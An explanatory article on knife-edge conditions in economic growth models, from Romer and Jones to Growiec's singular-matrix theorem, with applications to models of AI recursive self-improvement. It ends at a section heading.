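# The knife-edge character of steady exponential growth in self-improvement models

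## The self-improvement equation and its three kinds of growth

Self-improvement models describe mathematically a quantity whose current level affects how fast it grows. Economists have used them since the 1960s to explain why productivity keeps rising. In their models, the ideas a society already has affect how quickly it finds new ones. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now apply the same equations to AI systems that help to build their successors. In the simplest of these models, steady exponential growth, meaning growth by the same percentage every year, occurs only if a single exponent equals exactly one. If the exponent is slightly larger, growth accelerates until the model breaks down. If it is slightly smaller, the percentage growth rate keeps falling for ever. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition. Charles Jones turned it into a test for theories of economic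 growth, and Jakub Growiec later generalised it.

### Growth rates, elasticities and feedback

Let A be the level of technology, the quantity that improves itself. Depending on the model, A may measure an economy's productivity, an algorithm's efficiency or an AI system's capability. The speed of progress, dA/dt, is the amount A gains per unit of time, and the growth rate, g, is that speed divided by A. If a technology climbs from 100 to 110 in one year, and much later from 1,000 to 1,010 in one year, its speed is the same both times, but its growth rate has dropped from 10% to 1%. Under exponential growth g is constant, so the speed must rise in proportion to A.

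An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and all other inputs stay the same. If raising the number of researchers by 1% raises the number of discoveries per year by 0.5%, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5. For a power function such as Y = X^a, the elasticity equals the exponent a at every level of X.

A feedback loop exists when a system's output today becomes an input tomorrow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies arguably have such loops. For example, steel is used in steel mills, and computers are used to design computers. Knowing that feedback exists therefore tells us very little about how growth will proceed, so the models focus on how strong the feedback is.

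### The equation and its solutions

The simplest self-improvement equation is

dA/dt = kA^p

where k is a positive constant that sets the pace and p is the total feedback exponent. Because the equation is a power function, p is also an elasticity: when A rises by 1%, progress becomes p% faster. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = kA^(p−1)

If p is exactly one, A disappears from the right-hand side and g stays constant at k. If p is above one, g rises as A rises, and if p is below one, g falls. Positive feedback alone therefore does not guarantee a rising growth rate. At p = 0.9, doubling A makes progress 87% faster, but the growth rate still falls because progress would have to become 100% faster to keep it constant. At p = 1.1, the same doubling makes progress 114% faster, so the growth rate rises.

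Cunningham and colleagues use the same three-way division for AI and call the exponential case "knife-edge". They call acceleration self-sustaining when the growth rate rises with A while all outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stay constant. Tadepalli (2026) states in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the growth rate rises with A exactly when the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is greater than one.

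To find the path of A over time, collect the terms in A on one side, so that A^(−p) dA = k dt, and integrate from a starting level A₀. Write g₀ for the growth rate at the start. For every p other than one the result is

A(t) = A₀ [1 + (1 − p) g₀ t]^(1/(1−p))

and for p = 1 it is the familiar exponential, A(t) = A₀ e^(g₀t).

When p is below one, the term in square brackets increases steadily with time, and A grows as a power of that term. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives examples: growth is linear when p is 0, quadratic when p is 1/2, and eventually resembles time raised to the power 1,000 when p is 0.999. Exponential growth at any rate eventually overtakes even the last of these.

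When p is above one, the bracket shrinks, and the power to which the formula raises it is negative. A therefore becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at the date

T = 1 / ((p − 1) g₀)

This is a finite-time singularity. It appears at p = 1.001 as surely as at p = 2, only later.

The growth rate g follows a simpler rule than A does. Its reciprocal, 1/g, changes by exactly 1 − p every year. If p = 1, the reciprocal stays constant. If p is below 1, it rises at a constant rate forever, and if p is above 1, it falls at a constant rate until it reaches zero.

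### A worked example

The table shows a century of growth under three exponents for a technology that starts at A = 1 and initially grows 10% a year, compounded continuously.

| Years elapsed | A at p = 0.9 | A at p = 1 | A at p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| 25 | 9.3 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 50 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 75 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 90 | 613 | 8,103 | 10 billion |
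| 100 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

After 100 years, the exponential path reaches about 22,000. The path with p = 0.9 reaches 1,024, and its growth rate has halved to 5%. With p = 1.1, the growth rate is 20% after 50 years and 100% after 90, and the path reaches its singularity at year 100.

Doubling times show why A can become infinite on a definite date. At p = 1, every doubling of A takes 6.9 years. At p = 1.1, the first takes 6.7 years and each later one takes about 7% less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 100 years, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. At p = 0.9, the first doubling takes 7.2 years and each later one takes about 7% longer than the last, so the tenth takes more than 13 years.

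Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, did this calculation for physical capital. He supposed that output equals capital raised to the power 1.05, so that 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output. If a tenth of output is invested and the capital stock starts at about one year's output, capital initially grows 10% a year and output becomes infinite in about 200 years. Solow did not mean the date literally. He objected that output in such a model exceeds every bound within a finite time ("before Christmas", as he put it), which is a much stronger claim than that it eventually exceeds any given bound.

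Writers on AI take a similar view of the singularities in their own models. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a capability to become infinite, and treats the date T as a sign that the equation must stop fitting some time before then. Exponential growth has a limited range too, since bacteria in a dish double regularly only until the food runs short. An equation with a singularity may still describe a long period of growth well, but the length of that period depends on facts outside the equation. The singularity is also a feature of this family of equations, since other formulas allow growth that is faster than exponential and never becomes infinite.

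### How soon a departure shows

The three columns are hard to tell apart in the first rows of the table. After ten years the fastest path is about 10 percent ahead of the slowest, and noisy data could easily hide the gap. Solow thought that even his exponent of 1.05 might be impossible to detect.

The closer p is to one, the more A has to rise before its growth looks different from a steady exponential. Since g = kA^(p−1), the growth rate for p above one doubles when A rises by a factor of 2^(1/(p−1)). That factor is 4 for p = 1.5, 1,024 for p = 1.1, and about a million for p = 1.05. For p below one, the growth rate halves instead, which takes a 1,024-fold rise in A at p = 0.9. If a technology growing at 10% improves tenfold at p = 1.1, its growth rate rises to 12.6%, a change that many other causes could produce.

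All of these thresholds are amounts of improvement, so for a given p, the time needed to reach them depends only on the initial growth rate. With p = 1.1, an economy whose productivity grows 2% a year would take 500 years to reach the singularity. A technology that triples every year has a continuous growth rate of about 110%, so the formula for T gives about nine years, and its growth rate would double in the first four and a half. The same small departure of p from one would therefore matter little in the history of national income but would dominate the technology's growth within a decade.

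Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is an improvement of about 2.5 times a year, which is close to tripling. If A measured this efficiency and p were 1.1, the singularity would come about eleven years after the start. But we can't infer p from the 700-fold improvement, because the resources put into AI research also grew over those years, and the simple equation assumes that nothing external contributes to A's growth.

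Some of this depends on how one measures A. If one researcher records A and another records its square, the square grows twice as fast in percentage terms, and its exponent lies half as far from one. The two researchers therefore disagree about p but agree on the kind of growth and on the date of any singularity. Taking the logarithm of A is a bigger change, because it turns exponential growth into linear growth. Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their progress has been roughly linear on the Elo scale, the standard rating for chess players, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, because an Elo rating is essentially the logarithm of those odds. A claim that a technology has p equal to one is therefore also a claim about the scale used to measure it.

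### Slowing growth need not stop

Growth can continue even as its rate falls towards zero. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, object to a choice between exponential growth and stagnation because it leaves out everything in between. The economist Alwyn Young presented such a choice in 1998, when he wrote that, without knowledge spillovers strong enough for constant growth, development "grinds to a halt".

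Their alternative is "regular growth", in which the growth rate g always falls at a percentage rate proportional to g itself. They call the factor of proportionality, β, the damping coefficient. The self-improvement equation satisfies this condition with β = 1 − p. At p = 0.9, a technology growing 10% a year has a growth rate that is shrinking by 1% a year, from 10% to 9.9%. As g falls, its percentage rate of decline also falls, so A grows without bound.

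For any p between zero and one, A grows without limit and gains more each year than the year before. At p = 0 it gains the same amount every year, which Groth and colleagues call arithmetic growth. When p is below zero, the yearly gains shrink, but A still grows without limit. A stagnates completely only in the limit as β goes to infinity. With the starting values of the worked example, A after a century is 36 at p = 0.5, 11 at p = 0 and 4.6 at p = −1. At p = 0.9, A reaches 22,000 in year 172, compared with year 100 on the exponential path.

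Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, likewise uses regular growth to show that a variable need not settle at a finite value when its growth rate goes to zero. Groth's lecture note *Robustness issues and scale effects* (2016) contrasts regular growth with logistic growth, the S-shaped curve of a population that fills its habitat. In logistic growth, the growth rate goes to zero because the variable approaches an upper bound. The equation dA/dt = kA^p has no such bound, whatever the exponent, so modeling a highest possible level of efficiency or intelligence, if one exists, requires an extra term.

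Regular growth also looks odd when traced backwards, since the path with p = 0.9 in the example reaches zero 100 years before the start. Groth and colleagues do not see this as a problem, because they think a regularity may belong to one historical epoch and its institutions. They also fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War, and found damping coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany, which would correspond to p = 0.83 and p = −0.43. The fit was close, but they did not claim that it was better than the usual interpretation, in which the same countries were approaching a steady exponential path. A falling growth rate over a few decades is compatible with both.

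### Where the exponent comes from

So far p has been a bare number. In growth theory it has parts, and the idea production function separates them. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, presents it in essentially this form:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^φ

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is research effort (in the simplest version, the number of researchers), and δ is a constant for their productivity.

The spillover exponent, φ, measures how existing ideas affect the discovery of new ones when research effort stays the same. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, as calculus did for physicists, which economists call standing on shoulders. But they can also use up the ideas that are easiest to find. Jones compares this to a pond stocked with 100 fish, in which each catch makes the next one harder. If the two effects cancel out, φ is zero and a given team finds the same number of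 new ideas every year. The exponent is positive if the help from earlier work is stronger and negative if depletion is.

The effort exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in discovery that comes from 1% more research effort at a given moment. If λ is one, twice as many researchers find twice as much. Jones suggests λ may well be below one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's results.

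Recent papers on AI mostly write 1 − β in place of φ, so that β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives example values for the economy as a whole of λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, which makes φ equal to −1.4. With these values, doubling the research workforce speeds up discovery by 68%, and doubling technology with an unchanged workforce cuts the growth rate to less than a fifth of what it was. To keep the growth rate constant while technology doubles, the economy would need about nine times as many researchers.

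The idea production function has two variables on its right-hand side, and it turns into the self-improvement equation only after one says how L behaves. Suppose first that research effort is constant. Then δL^λ is just a number, which plays the part of k, and

p = φ

A larger research workforce raises k, which makes everything happen sooner. It does not change the exponent, so the kind of growth stays the same.

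Now suppose that research effort is proportional to A, so that L = cA for some constant c. Substituting this into the function gives dA/dt = δc^λ A^(λ+φ), and so

p = λ + φ

Technology now helps its own progress in two ways. It changes how productive each researcher is, an effect measured by φ, and it increases the amount of research, whose effect on progress depends on λ.

In the AI case, effort is proportional to A because A measures the computational efficiency of AI systems that can do research as well as people. As Ord sets out, the amount of AI labour is the available computing power multiplied by A, because a system that needs half the computation can run in twice as many copies on the same machines. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and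 the workforce builds better AI systems. They estimate that, once AI systems match experts at this work for about what today's systems cost to run, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

Exact proportionality is a strong assumption. It leaves out human researchers and holds computing power constant. Ord adds that a model of this kind describes an explosion of labour, since A measures how efficiently the systems run, not how clever they are.

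Human history contains a similar loop. Jones describes a pre-industrial population so small that it needs perhaps 1,000 years to find one important idea. The idea raises incomes, more children survive, and the larger population finds its next idea after perhaps 800 years. Effort again rises with A, but not necessarily in proportion. If a 1% rise in A increases effort by η percent, the exponent becomes p = φ + λη, where η = 0 means constant effort and η = 1 means proportional effort. Cunningham and colleagues express the same sum as a total elasticity, which is the direct effect of A on its own progress plus the product of the elasticities along the path through AI capability.

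Instead of p, much of the AI literature reports the returns to research, which is λ divided by 1 − φ. This is the percentage gain in A that 1% more cumulative growth in research effort brings in the long run. When φ is below one and effort is proportional to A, the returns to research exceed one exactly when p does, so either number can be used to distinguish acceleration from slowdown. The two numbers differ when they are not equal to one. For example, the values for the whole economy give returns of about 0.31, while λ + φ is −0.65. The notation also varies, since Chan and colleagues write r for the returns to research and Ord uses r for the exponent p.

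How research effort changes over time can matter more than any property of the ideas themselves. Suppose λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, with A again starting at 1 and initially growing 10% a year. If the research workforce is constant, p is 0.5, and A rises 36-fold in a century while its growth rate falls below 2%. If the workforce instead grows in proportion to A, with λ and φ unchanged, p is 1.1 and A reaches a singularity at year 100.

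## Jones's argument that exponential growth needs an exact exponent

### Romer's exponent of one

Paul Romer's 1990 article *Endogenous Technological Change* explained economic growth as the result of research that people choose to do. Romer emphasised that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once. A company that wants to double its output of computer chips needs a second factory and a second workforce, but both factories can use the same design. If the company also finds a better design, its output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, whereas for machines it depends on the number per worker.

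Romer then had to choose how quickly researchers find new ideas. He set both λ and φ to one, which reduces the idea production function to dA/dt = δLA and the growth rate to

g = δL

A fixed number of researchers then keeps technology growing at a constant rate forever, even if no outside input grows. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, soon afterwards published models with essentially the same assumption.

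The equation implies that doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate, and that the growth rate keeps rising as long as the research workforce keeps growing. If the number of researchers grew by 4% a year, an economy that started out growing at 2% a year would be growing at more than 14% a year after 50 years.

In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), Charles Jones pointed out that the number of researchers had multiplied while American growth had shown no matching rise. He also objected that φ = 1 was an arbitrary choice. The economics of ideas explains why returns should increase, but it gives no reason for them to increase by exactly the amount that steady growth requires. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, allows that a correct measure of research might show no rise in its share of the workforce, so the first objection could still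 turn out to be wrong. The second would still hold in that case, and it grew into a general criticism of growth theory.

Several economists tried to keep φ = 1 without implying that growth speeds up as the population rises, by spreading research over a growing number of products. Jones replied in *Growth: With or Without Scale Effects?* (1999) that this adds a second exact condition, because the number of products must rise precisely in proportion to the population.

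### Semi-endogenous growth, step by step

Jones's 1995 model kept Romer's nonrival ideas but let φ take any value below one. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research inside it produces the growth, but the long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows, which is set outside the model.

The derivation takes three steps. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the growth rate:

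g = δL^λ A^(φ−1)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln g = ln δ + λ ln L − (1 − φ) ln A

The last step is to differentiate with respect to time. The time derivative of a logarithm is a growth rate, so ln L turns into the growth rate of effort, n, and ln A turns into g itself:

d(ln g)/dt = λn − (1 − φ)g

The left-hand side is the percentage rate at which the growth rate is changing. Growing research effort pushes the growth rate up by λn a year. The other term pulls it down, because with φ below one each further percentage gain in A takes more effort than the last, and the faster A grows, the sooner those harder gains arrive. The push and the pull are equal when

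g = λn / (1 − φ)

The steady growth rate of technology is the returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), multiplied by the growth rate of effort. If λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, the returns to research are 1.2. If effort then grows 2% a year, technology growth settles at 2.4% a year.

The economy's growth rate moves toward this value on its own. If technology is growing at 10%, the pull is 5% a year and the push only 1.2%, so within a year the growth rate falls from 10% to about 9.6%. If technology is growing at 1%, the pull is only 0.5%, and the growth rate rises slowly. The same reasoning holds for every φ below one, because 1 − φ is then positive and the pull strengthens as g rises. At φ = 1 there is no pull, and g grows at the rate λn indefinitely. Above one, the second term also pushes g up, and A becomes infinite in finite time.

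A small error in φ therefore matters much less here than a small error in p does in the self-improvement equation. The long-run growth rate is 2% a year with φ = 0.4 and 3% with φ = 0.6, but growth is exponential in both cases. The rate becomes much more sensitive to φ as φ approaches one, reaching 12% a year at φ = 0.9 and 120% at φ = 0.99.

The table follows the growth rate over two centuries with λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.5.

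| Years elapsed | Starts at 10%, effort grows 2% a year | Starts at 1%, effort grows 2% a year | Starts at 2.4%, effort constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 25 | 5.5% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0.7% |

The growth rates in the first two columns slowly approach 2.4% from opposite sides. The gap between 1/g and its final value shrinks at rate λn, which here is 1.2% a year.

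Stability also changes what a government can achieve by paying for research. If it doubles the research workforce once and the workforce then keeps growing at 2%, technology growth jumps from 2.4% to 3.6% and gradually returns to 2.4%. The country ends up with about 2.3 times the technology it would otherwise have had, but it grows no faster than before. In Romer's model, the same doubling would raise the growth rate permanently. Jones found that the share of people in research still does not appear in the formula for long-run growth when he adds physical capital, education and a market for inventions.

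All of this assumes that effort grows independently of A. If A also raises effort, with elasticity η, the total feedback exponent φ + λη replaces φ in the second term, and the pull disappears when φ + λη reaches one.

### When research effort stops growing

The semi-endogenous path continues only if effort grows exponentially. Adding the same number of researchers every year is not enough, because the percentage increase then shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate of technology. If effort stops growing, only the pull is left, as in the last column of the table. Technology still improves without limit, but at an ever lower rate.

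Jones replaces Romer's requirement that dA/dt be exactly proportional to A with the requirement that the yearly increase in effort be exactly proportional to current effort. This equation, dL/dt = nL, also has an exponent of one.

For most of history, research effort has come from people. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) conclude that permanent growth in such models depends in practice on population growth, since it is hard to think of another input that keeps growing but can't be produced. The research workforce can grow faster than the population while the share of people in research rises, but that share can't exceed 100%.

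Jones estimated how much of American growth since the 1950s came from temporary sources of this kind. Income per person grew about 2% a year. He attributes 0.7 percentage points of that to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to better use of talent and resources, 0.2 to a higher proportion of people in work, and the remaining 0.3 to population growth. He describes parts of the calculation as back-of-the-envelope, and the split between population and research share depends on assuming that the overall degree of increasing returns is one third. With that figure and population growth of 1% a year, living standards would grow about 0.3% a year in the long run.

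That estimate also weakens the case for looking for an exact exponent. Economists wanted a linear equation because American growth had been steady for so long. But if four fifths of that growth came from changes that cannot continue and happened to proceed smoothly, the economy was never on the balanced growth path that the equation describes.

Growth in research effort already shows signs of slowing. The number of researchers in the United States grew 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. Jones sees two ways the slowdown might end. First, many more people could become researchers, since fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people do research full time. On his figures, however, seven times as many researchers would eventually raise incomes by a factor of only 1.9, and growth would then fall back. Second, machines could take over the search for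 ideas. Effort would then depend on technology again, and the size of φ + λη would determine what kind of growth follows.

### Where each theory puts its linear equation

In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones extended his criticism of Romer's exponent to the whole field. Any model with steady exponential growth, he argued, must contain an equation in which the growth of some quantity X is exactly proportional to X, so that the exponent on X is one. If the exponent is slightly off, long-run exponential growth fades or explodes. Theories of growth differ mainly in what X is and how they explain the factor of proportionality. He called this the linearity critique because an equation with an exponent of one is linear in X.

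Jones traces the worry that exponential growth needs an exact exponent to the 1960s, and cites the view that it helped keep early models of self-generated growth from catching on. Solow revived it in 1994 against the generation of models that followed Romer's. But Jones did not think the older theory, which Solow had founded, was any less vulnerable to it. In Solow's 1956 model, capital cannot sustain exponential growth because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Economists therefore add a technology that improves by a fixed percentage every year, dA/dt = gA. This equation is also linear, and the theory does not explain why it should be.

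Jones adds two qualifications. When a model has several growing quantities, the linear equation may be implicit in how they interact. And the exponent has to equal one only in the long run, so it may differ from one at first.

He then proposed holding people's decisions fixed, such as the share of income they invest or the hours they study, and checking whether doubling X doubles the amount it gains per year. The table gives his answers for four families of models.

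| What grows in proportion to itself | What an exponent of one requires | Exponent Jones finds natural |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capital | Twice the machines produce twice the output | About 1/3 |
| Human capital (skills) | A person with twice the skill learns twice as much per hour | About 0 |
| Ideas | Twice the ideas make each researcher find twice as many new ones | No clear value, but little reason for 1 |
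| Population | Twice as many people have twice as many children | 1 |

For capital, the exponent is the elasticity of output with respect to capital. In a competitive economy where investment has no side benefits, this equals the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, roughly a third. For the exponent to equal one, each firm's investment would have to benefit other firms by exactly enough to make up the difference. Solow objected that if an older theory of this type were right, a country could permanently raise its industrial growth just by investing more, and it would be hard to explain why so few poor countries had done so.

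The human capital model comes from Robert Lucas, who assumed in 1988 that skills grow in proportion to the skills people already have. Jones imagines somebody who studies ten hours a week for ever. It seems natural that every week adds about the same amount, which means an exponent of zero. Jones later asked whether a child whose parents have twice as much human capital as another's learns twice as much per hour at school. Lucas's equation also implies that countries where people study more should grow faster permanently, and that the spread of schooling in the twentieth century should have raised growth rates, but neither happened. Lucas said openly that he chose the linear form because it produces sustained growth.

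For ideas, Jones thought one could argue for a negative, zero or positive φ, but he saw little intuition or evidence for a φ of exactly one.

Economists could have given up on models with steady growth. Jones considered this but did not see where it would lead, since any model has to reproduce more than a century of nearly constant American growth and will probably need a nearly linear equation to do it. That record may require the exponent to be close to one, but it can't require it to be exactly one because, as Growiec notes, no statistical test on real data will ever reject a sufficiently small departure.

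### Population as the natural home of linearity

Only population passed the test, and Jones built a theory on it in a paper that he first circulated in 1997 and published in 2003. In a draft of that paper, *Population and Ideas*, Jones (1998) describes work on endogenous growth as a search for the right linear differential equation. He argues that the assumption of linearity is so important that it should have a compelling justification. He proposes basing it on what he calls a fact of nature, that "people reproduce in proportion to their number".

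Population growth alone does not make anyone richer, so Jones's theory also relies on Romer's nonrival ideas. More people find more ideas, and everybody can use every idea, so income per person rises with the size of the population. Jones's version still needs increasing returns, but they no longer have to be of an exact size, because the linear equation for population is what makes growth exponential.

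Jones has since defended the choice in two ways. First, he treats population growth as a historical fact and asks only what it implies for incomes, leaving others to explain the growth itself. Second, he appeals to biology, where one cell becomes two, then four, then eight. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes, and with unlimited food a colony would outweigh the earth within two days.

Proportional growth is easier to justify for people than for ideas. When a population doubles, the additional families resemble the first ones and can have children in the same way, just as a second identical plant with identical workers ought to produce as much as the first. But doubling the stock of ideas means adding different ideas, and nothing guarantees that these help researchers as much as the earlier ones did.

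But a second plant produces as much as the first only if it has the same materials, and the bacteria example has the same condition. Solow doubted Jones's fact of nature in a 2003 reply that Growiec quotes. He argued that birth rates "can and probably do depend on population size", because fertility in rich societies is a social matter, and environmental and social limits tend to bend population growth into an S-shaped logistic curve. Growiec adds that logistic equations best describe isolated animal populations, and asks whether people are really so different.

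If Solow is right, the exponent on population is not one, and the results that depend on it change, though perhaps slowly. Suppose population initially grows 2% a year and the exponent is 0.9. Population growth would still be 1.7% after a century and would take five centuries to fall to 1%. But technology growth would also fall towards zero, as it would in Romer's model with a φ slightly below one.

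### Fertility as a choice

Jones's theory lets parents choose how many children to have, so steady growth also requires their choices to keep births per person constant while incomes rise without limit. Higher incomes make children easier to afford, but they increase the wages parents give up to care for them. Births per person stay constant only if these two effects cancel exactly.

Suppose population growth has an elasticity of −0.1 with respect to income. Each tenfold rise in income then cuts population growth by about a fifth, and long-run growth fades. If the elasticity were slightly positive, richer people would have more children, who would find more ideas and become richer still, and growth would explode. Jones's theory therefore produces steady exponential growth only if this elasticity is exactly zero, much as Romer's requires an exponent of exactly one. Growiec thinks an exact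 condition is unavoidable because requiring exponential growth creates it, whichever equation it ends up in. He also thinks that some empirical studies make the equation for knowledge a more plausible place for it than the equation for population.

Jones had already allowed for part of this. He wrote that even if people reproduce in proportion to their number, the population may not grow forever. In a 2001 model, he had assumed that population growth eventually falls to zero.

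The actual figures are lower still. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, reports United Nations estimates from 2019 of the average number of children per woman. A stable population needs slightly more than two. The figure was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and in high-income countries as a group, 1.4 in Japan, and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. These figures are consistent with the linear equation, because a population that shrinks when every couple has 1.7 children is still changing in proportion to its size.

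For technology, a shrinking population is much worse than a constant one. If effort falls by η percent a year (η now being a rate of decline), the equation for the growth rate becomes

d(ln g)/dt = −λη − (1 − φ)g

With φ below one, both terms now pull downwards. The growth rate falls so fast that all future improvements add up to a finite amount, and A levels off at

A₀ [1 + (1 − φ) g₀ / (λη)]^(1/(1−φ))

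where A₀ and g₀ are the starting values. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result: living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. With technology growing 1% a year at the start, a population falling 1% a year, λ = 1 and φ = −2, technology ends up only about 59% above its starting level.

Romer's exponent does not prevent this outcome. With φ = 1, the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, so it falls as the population shrinks, and technology levels off at about 2.7 times its starting level. With a constant population, Romer's model gives exponential growth forever, and φ below one gives growth that slows but never stops. Whether the population grows or shrinks therefore matters more for the distant future than the dispute over φ. In Jones's models, people grow richer without limit if fertility settles at 2.2 children per woman, but not if it settles at 1.9.

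### How much exactness matters

Temple (2003), in *The Long‐Run implications of Growth Theories*, argued that the traditional emphasis on long-run outcomes in judging growth models is often misguided. In his view, it draws too much attention to knife-edge assumptions and may lead researchers to models, or interpretations of the evidence, that are not wholly sensible.

Small departures from an exponent of one take a long time to show, which supports Temple when the exponent is close to one. If research effort is constant and technology initially grows 2% a year, the growth rate takes 1,000 years to halve when φ is 0.95. An economist who sets φ to one to study the next fifty years therefore makes a very small error, and it would be odd to reject the model for what it implies about the year 3000.

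The distinction between temporary and permanent effects on growth also matters much less in practice when φ is close to one. Jones calculated that if φ is 0.8, an economy whose technology grows 1% a year in the long run but is currently growing at 2% would take 203 years to lose half of the extra growth. For a government deciding whether to subsidize research, an effect that lasts this long is practically permanent.

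This defence applies only to exponents near one, and Jones's original objection was that φ is far from one. He takes the aggregate American data to be roughly consistent with φ = −2, at which the economy loses half of the extra growth in 14 years. A government relying on a model with φ = 1 would therefore misjudge the results of its own policy within a generation. The defence is also weaker for technologies that improve very fast, because even a small departure from one soon shows.

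## Growiec's proof that every model of steady growth has a knife-edge

Jones had found a linear equation in each family of growth theories he examined, which left open whether a cleverer model could avoid one. In *Beyond the Linearity Critique*, Growiec (2007) proved that any model with a path of constant growth, however many variables it has, must satisfy at least one exact condition. In 2010 he extended the proof from exponential growth to any other curve that a modeller fixes in advance. This weakens the result as an objection to exponential growth in particular, because the other curves require exact conditions too.

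### A definition of knife-edge

Growiec calls a condition on a model's parameters a knife-edge condition if the set of values that satisfy it has an empty interior in the space of all possible values. This means that arbitrarily close to any value that satisfies the condition, there are values that violate it. The condition p = 1 is a knife-edge because every interval around 1 contains other numbers. The condition p > 1 is not, because 1.1 satisfies it along with every number between 1.05 and 1.15. A knife-edge condition can hold for infinitely many values. If two parameters must add up to exactly one, the pairs that satisfy the condition form a line in a plane, but an arbitrarily small change to either parameter alone violates it.

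Whether a model has a knife-edge depends on what the modeller allows to vary. Jones's semi-endogenous model has none if population growth is fixed and only λ and φ can change, but it has one if the population equation can change too.

### Earlier counts of exact conditions

Economists had already counted the exact conditions in particular models. Li (1999), in *Endogenous vs. Semi-endogenous Growth in a Two-R&D-Sector Model*, studied an economy in which some researchers invent new kinds of product and others improve the quality of existing ones. Each group learns from the other's discoveries. For both kinds of progress to continue at constant rates, the number of researchers must grow exactly as fast as the work gets harder in each field. This gives two equations. For one possible set of spillovers they are

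n = 0.5g_v + 0.8g_q

n = 0.8g_v + 0.5g_q

where n is population growth, g_v is the growth rate of the number of products and g_q is the growth rate of their quality. If population grows 1.3% a year, the only solution is 1% for both. Subsidies and patents do not appear in the equations, so a government cannot change long-run growth with them.

Policy can affect long-run growth only if the two equations are the same. This requires two exact equalities, because both fields must benefit equally from knowledge about products and equally from knowledge about quality. Suppose both equations were n = 0.5g_v + 0.8g_q. Growth rates of 1% and 1% would satisfy them, and so would 1.8% and 0.5%, so subsidies could help determine which pair the economy settles on. In *Growth and scale effects*, Li (2002) considered any number of research fields and found that with k fields, policy can affect growth only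 if at least k such equalities hold. Economists had added a second kind of research to Romer's model hoping to preserve the influence of policy, but by Li's count this made that influence depend on more equalities.

Li took exponential population growth for granted. Christiaans (2004), in *Types of balanced growth*, proved that a steady state generally requires knife-edge conditions. If a modeller assumes a linear population equation, the only models that need no further knife-edge conditions are semi-endogenous ones in which a larger population does not mean faster growth.

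### The singular matrix

Growiec's 2007 theorem covers all these models at once. Take a model with several variables, such as technology, population and capital, and suppose the growth rate of each depends on the current levels of all of them. The levels change over time, so the growth rates normally change too. By the chain rule, growth rate number i changes at the speed

dgᵢ/dt = Mᵢ₁g₁ + Mᵢ₂g₂ + … + Mᵢₙgₙ

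where Mᵢⱼ is the derivative of growth rate i with respect to the logarithm of variable j. The numbers Mᵢⱼ form a square matrix, M, which records how every growth rate responds to every variable.

On a balanced growth path every growth rate is constant, so the left-hand side is zero for every i. But the growth rates are not all zero, because otherwise nothing would be growing. M therefore turns a list of numbers that are not all zero into a list of zeros, which only a singular matrix, meaning one whose determinant is zero, can do.

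A matrix is singular only if its determinant is exactly zero. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc. The rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) give 4 − 4 = 0, but changing the last entry to 4.001 makes the determinant 0.001, so the matrix is no longer singular. Arbitrarily small changes to the entries can make the determinant of a singular matrix of any size nonzero, so the set of singular matrices has an empty interior.

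With one variable, the matrix is a single number. For the self-improvement equation that number is (p − 1)g, which is zero only if p is one. The theorem therefore covers the simplest case, but with several variables it doesn't require any individual equation to be linear. A singular matrix is necessary for a balanced growth path but not sufficient, because the growth rates that make the right-hand side zero must also be the ones the model produces.

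A modeller might try to escape by using a higher-order equation, in which the acceleration of progress depends on the level of technology and its current speed. Suppose

d²A/dt² = cA^a (dA/dt)^b

Treating the speed dA/dt as a second variable turns this into a pair of ordinary growth equations, so the theorem applies again. On an exponential path the level, the speed and the acceleration all grow at the same rate, so a + b must equal exactly one, though neither exponent has to be one by itself.

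Models in discrete time also have a knife-edge. If technology A improves once a year by kA^p, its growth rate is kA^(p−1), which is constant only if p = 1. Under a more general rule, growth is steady only if the percentage gain is the same at every level of technology the path reaches, so a small change to the rule at any one of those levels makes growth unsteady.

### Ideas and population

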